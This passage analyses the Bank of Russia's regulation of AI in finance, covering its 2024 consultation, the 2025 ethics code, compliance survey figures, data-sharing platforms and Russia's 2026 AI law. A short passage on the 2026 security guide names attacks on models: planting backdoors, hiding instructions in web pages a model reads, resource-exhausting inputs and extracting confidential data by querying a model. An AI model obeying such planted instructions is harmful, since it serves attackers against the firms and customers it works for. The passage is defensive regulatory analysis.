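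Most respondents expected AI to change financial firms' business models substantially over that period. One cited "Intelligent Money", in which AI manages all of a person's financial products together. A minority expected no overhaul or breakthrough, because of the likely pace of the technology and the state of data, infrastructure and investment.

### Which risks they ranked highest

All respondents agreed that the risks in the 2023 report were relevant. They considered four groups the most significant:

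- data and information security, including leaks of personal data, cyberattacks and digital fraud;
- model risk, including hallucinations, poor testing and misread results;
- abuse of a dominant position by large firms;
- ethical risks and violations of consumers' rights.

The Bank of Russia gave no scores for these groups, so we can't tell how far apart they were. Respondents also named financial stability as a significant external risk, but left it out of this top group. On outsourcing, they worried that a developer might shut down, that hardware might run short, and that some tasks still required foreign technology.

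Some respondents wanted to add "regulatory risk" to the list, meaning both excessive regulation and legal uncertainty, such as not knowing who is liable for harm caused by AI. These complaints are in tension, because ending the uncertainty about liability requires a rule or a court decision.

Respondents did not agree on how to measure risk. They suggested looking at a system's reliability, autonomy and explainability, its use of personal data, and the importance of the process it affects. Possible numerical measures included the size of losses, the number of incidents and the time needed to recover. The Bank's three tiers of risk therefore still had no thresholds after the consultation.

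The answers about what firms avoid are more informative because they describe decisions firms had already made. Some were extremely cautious about generative AI because its results are hard to explain, they had no effective way to assess the quality of its output, and they could be liable for bad recommendations. Fear of liability was evidently restraining some firms even without an AI-specific law. Others were wary of systems that decide without human control, facial recognition where it threatens privacy, and models that assess risk from unstructured data.

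### What customers know, and what the law might add

Only some respondents told customers when they were using AI in chatbots, credit scoring or automated insurance decisions. Most of those that used AI to deal with customers said customers could refuse it. The Bank of Russia gave no percentages for either answer, although it had asked whether and at what stage firms disclosed their use of AI, and whether and how customers could opt out.

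An opt-out does little good without disclosure, since a customer who thinks a chatbot is a person has no reason to opt out. The opt-out that respondents described concerned interaction with AI, so it might let a loan applicant speak to an employee while a model still decides on the application. The Bank recognised that risks to consumers grow when they don't know AI is being used or cannot refuse it, so the uneven disclosure was a weakness in current practice by the Bank's own standard.

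When the Bank asked where the law might need to change, respondents gave two main examples. The first was deepfakes, which fraudsters can use to deceive customers or manipulate markets. Voluntary codes may lead banks to check identities more carefully, but they are of limited use against deepfakes because fraudsters will not follow them.

The other example was a duty to explain to customers the grounds for a decision made with AI. This would fill the gap in the Bank's 2023 examples of existing rules on refused loans. It could also restrict which models a lender can use, because a firm that could not explain a model's results could not comply. The idea came up even though the industry dominated the consultation, but respondents said only that it was worth working on, and the Bank did not report how many had raised it.

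### What the Bank undertook in May 2024

The Bank kept its 2023 position on AI-specific rules. It also promised to systematically monitor AI risks and how firms manage them, with attention to generative AI and models that are hard to explain.

The Bank of Russia committed to developing soft-law proposals, which could become an ethics code for finance or additions to the existing general codes. The second option accommodated the minority who opposed a separate code. The commitment is unconditional in the chapter on regulation but qualified by "if necessary" in the conclusions.

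The plans for data were the most detailed, and they closely followed the respondents' priorities. Firms had named the availability and quality of data as the most important condition for developing AI, and they most needed to be able to process and exchange anonymised personal data. They wanted the state to provide information on taxes, employment, income and property, as well as medical and passport data. The listed respondents included no consumer organisation, so the people whose medical records firms wanted had little input.

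The Bank promised to give special attention to the rules on anonymised data and to work on the legal status of synthetic data. It would also look for barriers that stop firms from developing models together, and consider whether the law should define trusted intermediaries, which are platforms where firms could share data and train models jointly. Respondents thought such cooperation would help firms recognise images and language and combat fraud and cyberattacks. For example, a bank could learn from a fraud scheme that had so far hit only its competitors. Some respondents doubted that rivals would cooperate without active state involvement. Joint models could increase the risk, described by the Bank in 2023, that many firms would make the same mistake at once.

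Finally, the Bank would analyse whether to change the law to address risks that respondents had identified and existing rules missed. The analysis would cover deepfakes and the duty to explain decisions. The Bank did not commit to proposing either change or set a deadline for the analysis.

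## The 2025 ethics code and what followed

The Bank of Russia wrote a separate ethics code for finance, an idea that most respondents had thought worth exploring. On 9 July 2025 it sent the Code to financial firms as an annex to information letter IN-016-13/91. The Code is advisory and covers banks, including the Russian branches of foreign ones, and other financial firms. The Bank of Russia also recommends that firms require contractors it does not supervise to follow the Code, including many of the developers who build the models.

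In 2023 the Bank of Russia had suggested preparing such a code jointly with the market, but it wrote the text itself after monitoring how firms use AI. It drew on an existing Russian AI ethics code for all industries, international practice, responses to its 2023 report and further consultations with market participants, so firms still had some influence. Under the Bank's own definitions, the Code is soft law rather than self-regulation because the Bank wrote it. This may have helped customers, since the Bank could include measures that firms would not have chosen.

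The Code's first aim is to raise trust in AI, which was low. In an October 2025 poll that the Bank cites, 43% of customers viewed AI in banking positively, but only 12% would let AI arrange a loan for them. Russia's national AI strategy sets a target of 80% public trust in AI by 2030.

### The five principles

Under the principle of human-centredness, firms should let customers deal with an employee instead of AI, and have an employee review a decision made with AI if the customer asks. The review matters more for loan applicants because it applies to the decision itself. But the Bank of Russia set no deadline or standard for reviews, so an employee who simply confirms the model's score would comply. Firms should also measure customers' satisfaction with AI services and consider how age, education or disability might affect the service people receive.

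Under the code's fairness principle, firms should not base decisions on discriminatory factors, and they should check that their data on social groups are complete, current and accurate. They should use customers' personal data to develop AI only where this makes a service substantially more effective. This test is lenient because a lender can often argue that more data would improve its model.

Transparency means telling customers about the use of AI where it isn't obvious, and giving them full and accurate information about its risks. Firms should also label text, images, audio and video from large generative models, unless the model only edited the material without substantially changing it, the use of AI is obvious, or there is no risk of harm to customers. A bank could therefore leave an AI-written market review unlabelled if it judged the text harmless.

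The principle of safety, reliability and efficiency covers the quality of data and models. Firms should record where their data came from, set their own quality measures, and test each system against them during development and regularly afterwards. The Bank mentions voluntary certification as one way to do this, although it had opposed compulsory certification of algorithms in 2023. Employees should also be able to take over important functions if the AI fails. A bank that has automated nearly all its retail lending would find this demanding, because it would have to keep enough staff trained in work they no longer do.

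The last principle, responsible risk management, has the most detailed measures. Firms should adopt rules on AI risk, keep a central register of models and log incidents. They should also name a person or unit responsible for following the rules. Respondents had split almost evenly over a central body to control AI, and the Bank's version is a compromise, since a small insurer can give the job to an existing risk manager. Each firm should then assign a risk level to every AI system, taking eight factors into account:

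- what the firm uses the AI for;
- whether developers used confidential data;
- how much money or reputation the firm could lose;
- how many customers the AI serves;
- how explainable its decisions are;
- whether a third party developed it;
- whether the training data came from third parties or the open internet;
- whether the AI has already caused incidents.

Under the Code, employees should control the decisions of any system with a high risk level, but each firm decides what counts as high because the Code, like the Bank's three tiers of risk, sets no thresholds. Two banks could rate the same scoring model differently, so that only one would need employees to control its decisions. The factor on losses also covers only the firm's own. A lender may lose very little by wrongly refusing a good borrower, even when the refusal stops the borrower from buying a home.

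### Explanations and discrimination

The Code is weakest on explaining decisions. Clause 2.5 recommends that firms explain what a customer must do for the AI to make a decision about providing a service. Suppose a model refuses a loan because the applicant recently changed jobs and has used most of her card limit. Read narrowly, the clause recommends only that the lender tell her which form to fill in and which data to provide, though a broader reading would include telling her what would improve her chances. Neither reading includes telling her why the lender refused this application.

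Firms may withhold even this information if they have reasonable grounds to think that disclosing it could make the AI less effective. The exception makes sense for fraud detection, where criminals could use an explanation to avoid detection, but the clause does not limit it to fraud. The exception makes less sense for credit, where a borrower who learns that late payments count against her may start paying on time.

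Respondents had suggested a duty to explain AI decisions, but the Code does not include one even as a recommendation. The Bank of Russia has, however, described a service that goes further than the Code. It uses a deep-learning model to show customers their credit rating and a method called SHAP to estimate how much each piece of data contributed to it. The service then names the two factors that lower the rating most and suggests what to do about them, such as asking a credit bureau to correct an error. The Bank presents this as an example of complying with clause 2.5, which supports the broader reading. The example also suggests that individual explanations are technically possible, at least for some scoring models.

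The list of discriminatory factors covers ethnicity, language, race, religion, and membership of parties and public associations. The words "in particular" make the list open-ended, but sex is not named. The omission is odd because the Bank's main example of bias in 2023 was a recruiting program that marked down women. The Bank may have wanted to leave room for insurers, who have actuarial reasons to consider sex when pricing life insurance, but it could have written an exception for them.

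The Code also has no measure for data that correlate with a listed factor. The Bank recommends checking the quality of data about social groups, but it does not recommend comparing the model's results across groups, such as the share of creditworthy applicants rejected in each. A lender could therefore follow every fairness clause without discovering that its model treats one group worse.

### Monitoring and further guidance

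In its 2025 report, the Bank of Russia called the Code a "living document" and said it planned to monitor compliance, issue guides on difficult topics and help the market compile a collection of best practices. Monitoring could have the largest effect, because the Bank would use it to find out which recommendations firms ignore and why. It could then make individual recommendations binding if necessary, starting with those that reduce risk. That possibility gives firms some reason to follow the Code while it is voluntary.

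The first guide, on information security, came out in June 2026. The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) called it the regulator's first document to systematise the risks of adopting AI. That description understates the 2023 report, which included a long list of risks, but the guide is much more technical. It covers attacks such as planting a backdoor in a model, hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read, and sending inputs designed to exhaust computing power. The Bank of Russia recommends that firms work out which attacks threaten them at each stage, from preparing data to running the model, and choose protection in proportion to the risk.

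Two recommendations in the guide could change how firms work. The first is that a person check the results, and be able to change them, when AI acts automatically in a critical process such as payments and the firm rates the security risk as high. The wording leaves open whether that person checks every payment, which would defeat the purpose of automation at a large bank, or only a sample, which would be an ordinary audit. The second is that firms write contracts that make AI suppliers liable for security breaches and require them to report weaknesses promptly. This settles part of the liability question between a bank and its supplier, but gives the customer no new claim against either.

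The next guide may cover risk management, including model risk. The Bank of Russia has binding rules on model risk only for banks, and it acknowledged that these are fairly general. It also cited respondents' earlier support for extending banks' methods to other firms. Microfinance companies and insurers could follow a guide, but it still would not oblige them to validate their models.

For the collection of best practices, the Bank proposed that industry associations describe AI services already in use and the clauses of the Code that each one satisfies. But the Bank's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply to a Financial Stability Board consultation, suggested that firms would also benefit from studying unsuccessful cases and why they failed. Such cases would be useful in the Russian collection too, because a lender launching its first scoring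 model could learn a lot from one that failed.

The reply also states the labelling rule more strictly than the Code does. In the reply, the Bank proposed labelling AI-generated material if the use of AI is not apparent from the context *or* if it could harm customers. Under the Code, a firm needs to label material only if both are true. The difference may be just loose drafting, but the market review from the earlier example would need a label under the reply's wording.

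### How far firms follow the Code

On 28 May 2026 the Bank of Russia published the results of its second consultation and announced that the market already followed the Code's recommendations, but it gave no figures for this in the announcement. The consultation drew 112 respondents, more than three times as many as the first, according to Business Magazine's *CB Announces Soft Regulation and Trusted Data-Sharing Platforms for AI* (2026). They included banks, insurers, securities firms, industry associations and infrastructure organisations. The list again has no consumer groups, which would be well placed to say whether firms disclose their use of AI.

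The best evidence on compliance comes from the survey the Bank of Russia ran in July 2025, as it published the Code. Firms had not yet had time to respond to it, so their answers describe what they were already doing. The table compares some of the Code's recommendations with these answers. "All AI users" means the 91 firms that used AI regularly or were running pilots, and "regular users" excludes those running only pilots.

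| Recommendation in the Code | Firms that reported doing it | Firms counted |
|---|---|---|
| Let customers switch from AI to an employee | 88% | All AI users |
| Document the datasets used to develop AI | 66% | All AI users |
| Document who is responsible for using the AI | 43% | All AI users |
| Name someone responsible for managing AI risks | 36% | Regular users |
| Let staff and customers report AI incidents | 27% | Regular users |
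| Have special rules for managing AI risks | About 20% | All AI users |
| Keep a database of AI incidents | 8% | Regular users |

The Bank's statement was plausible about customers' option to reach an employee, though practice varied. Some firms actively offered to connect customers with an employee, others did so only on direct request and did not make the option obvious, and some told customers to write to the support service. The statement would be true of risk management only if firms had changed a great deal in ten months. In July 2025, 66% of firms using AI had no special rules on AI risk, and 42% did not assess or classify the risk of their models. Among systemically important banks, only a quarter lacked special rules.

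Some of the low figures may reflect unanswered questions rather than missing procedures. When the Bank asked how likely various risks were to materialise, between 55% and 58% of AI users gave no answer for each risk. This makes weak support for the Bank's conclusion that firms do not tend to think AI significantly raises their risks. The Bank repeated that conclusion to the Financial Stability Board without mentioning the missing answers.

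The data on incidents are no better. More than 75% of AI users put the number of incidents close to zero, but 41% of firms kept no count, and a few reported thousands. The Bank reasonably inferred that firms disagree about what an incident is. A firm that logs every wrong answer from its chatbot will report far more incidents than one that logs only financial losses, even if the first firm's AI is safer. Until the Bank defines "incident", the logs it recommends won't be comparable between firms.

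The Bank's monitoring may also miss gradual changes. For most clauses under the other four principles, the Bank published compliance only in broad bands: more than 80% of regular users, between 50% and 80%, or less than 50%. A measure could spread from 51% of firms to 79% and stay in the same band. The answers are also firms' own descriptions of their conduct to the authority that supervises them.

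In August 2026 the state bank VTB signed a memorandum joining the Bank of Russia's Code. A news item about large banks signing up to the Code named only VTB. Sergei Bezbogov, VTB's deputy head of technology, said that clearer rules increase customers' trust and let the bank expand its use of AI with more confidence. The memorandum is a public commitment, which makes it easier to criticise VTB if it falls short, but it is not evidence of what the bank does. The same month Olga Shishlyannikova, who heads a Bank of Russia department, said that firms using AI still had to recheck its results. This suggests that people remain involved, although she gave no figures for how often they check.

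### Trusted intermediaries

The Bank's most ambitious proposal in 2025 concerned data. Many firms have too few customers or transactions to train good models alone, but they cannot easily pool their records. A firm can give personal data or bank secrets to a shared platform only on a specific legal basis such as the customer's consent, which is often hard to obtain. The state system for anonymised data created in 2024 helps little because it cannot receive bank or insurance secrets, and AI developers can currently use its data only to make state and municipal administration more effective.

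The Bank of Russia proposed a new legal basis for sharing data through trusted intermediaries, which would work like this:

1. Financial firms voluntarily send anonymised data to a protected platform.
2. Developers combine the data and train a model inside the platform.
3. The finished model leaves the platform, but nobody can download the data.

Market participants would set up the platforms and could run them commercially. The Bank would not take part directly, though it might supervise some of their work. The law could require operators to obtain permission, use certified security tools and insure their liability. India has had a similar project for training models on sensitive data since 2021.

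The Bank went too far in claiming that this design would completely exclude the risk of anyone extracting personal data. Its own 2026 security guide lists an attack in which someone obtains confidential information by interacting with a model. Anonymising the data first should reduce the danger, but a trained model can still reveal some of what it learned.

Firms could also cooperate without pooling data. In federated learning, each bank trains a fraud model on its own records and sends only the model's parameters to a third party, which combines them into a better model. In multi-party computation, several banks can calculate a customer's total savings without revealing their individual figures. The Bank of Russia found no direct ban on either method, but the legal status of the information exchanged is unclear.

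Respondents supported the platforms, and in May 2026 the Bank of Russia promised to draft proposals for regulating them.

### The general AI law

While the Bank was defending soft regulation for finance, the government was preparing a law on AI for the whole economy. On 18 March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development opened a consultation on a draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). At the banking congress in May, Governor Nabiullina accepted the need for a law that set out general concepts and encouraged Russian models, as Interfax reported.

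The government then narrowed the bill. According to Meduza (2026), by June it covered large foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers use to build chatbots and other products, rather than all AI. The same month, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the government had dropped compulsory labelling and postponed the rules on liability. According to Denuo, a presidential council on civil law had criticised the original version, partly because some provisions contradicted the Civil Code.

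The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes a framework of just 13 articles whose main obligations concern large foundation models. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, the start date was 1 September 2026, with some provisions deferred until March 2027.

For a borrower or policyholder, the law changes little. An ordinary credit-scoring model is not a large foundation model, so the main obligations don't apply to it. The Duma's text also omits the original provisions on liability, leaving open the question the Bank raised in 2023 and 2025. Customers still depend mainly on the Code for disclosure, human review and explanations of AI decisions.

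The law could matter more for the models that banks buy or adapt. It creates categories of "sovereign" and "national" AI for models developed by Russian companies that process and store data in Russia. A May draft would have let the government, with the Bank of Russia's agreement, require banks to use such models in certain cases, according to www1.ru (2026). Such a requirement would burden banks. Almost all of Russia's major AI systems are built on foreign models, as reported in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). In the Bank of Russia's 2025 survey, 62% of AI users were positive about the supply of AI products on the world market, but only 27% were positive about the supply of Russian ones. Firms also told the Bank that they needed to keep access to open foreign models.
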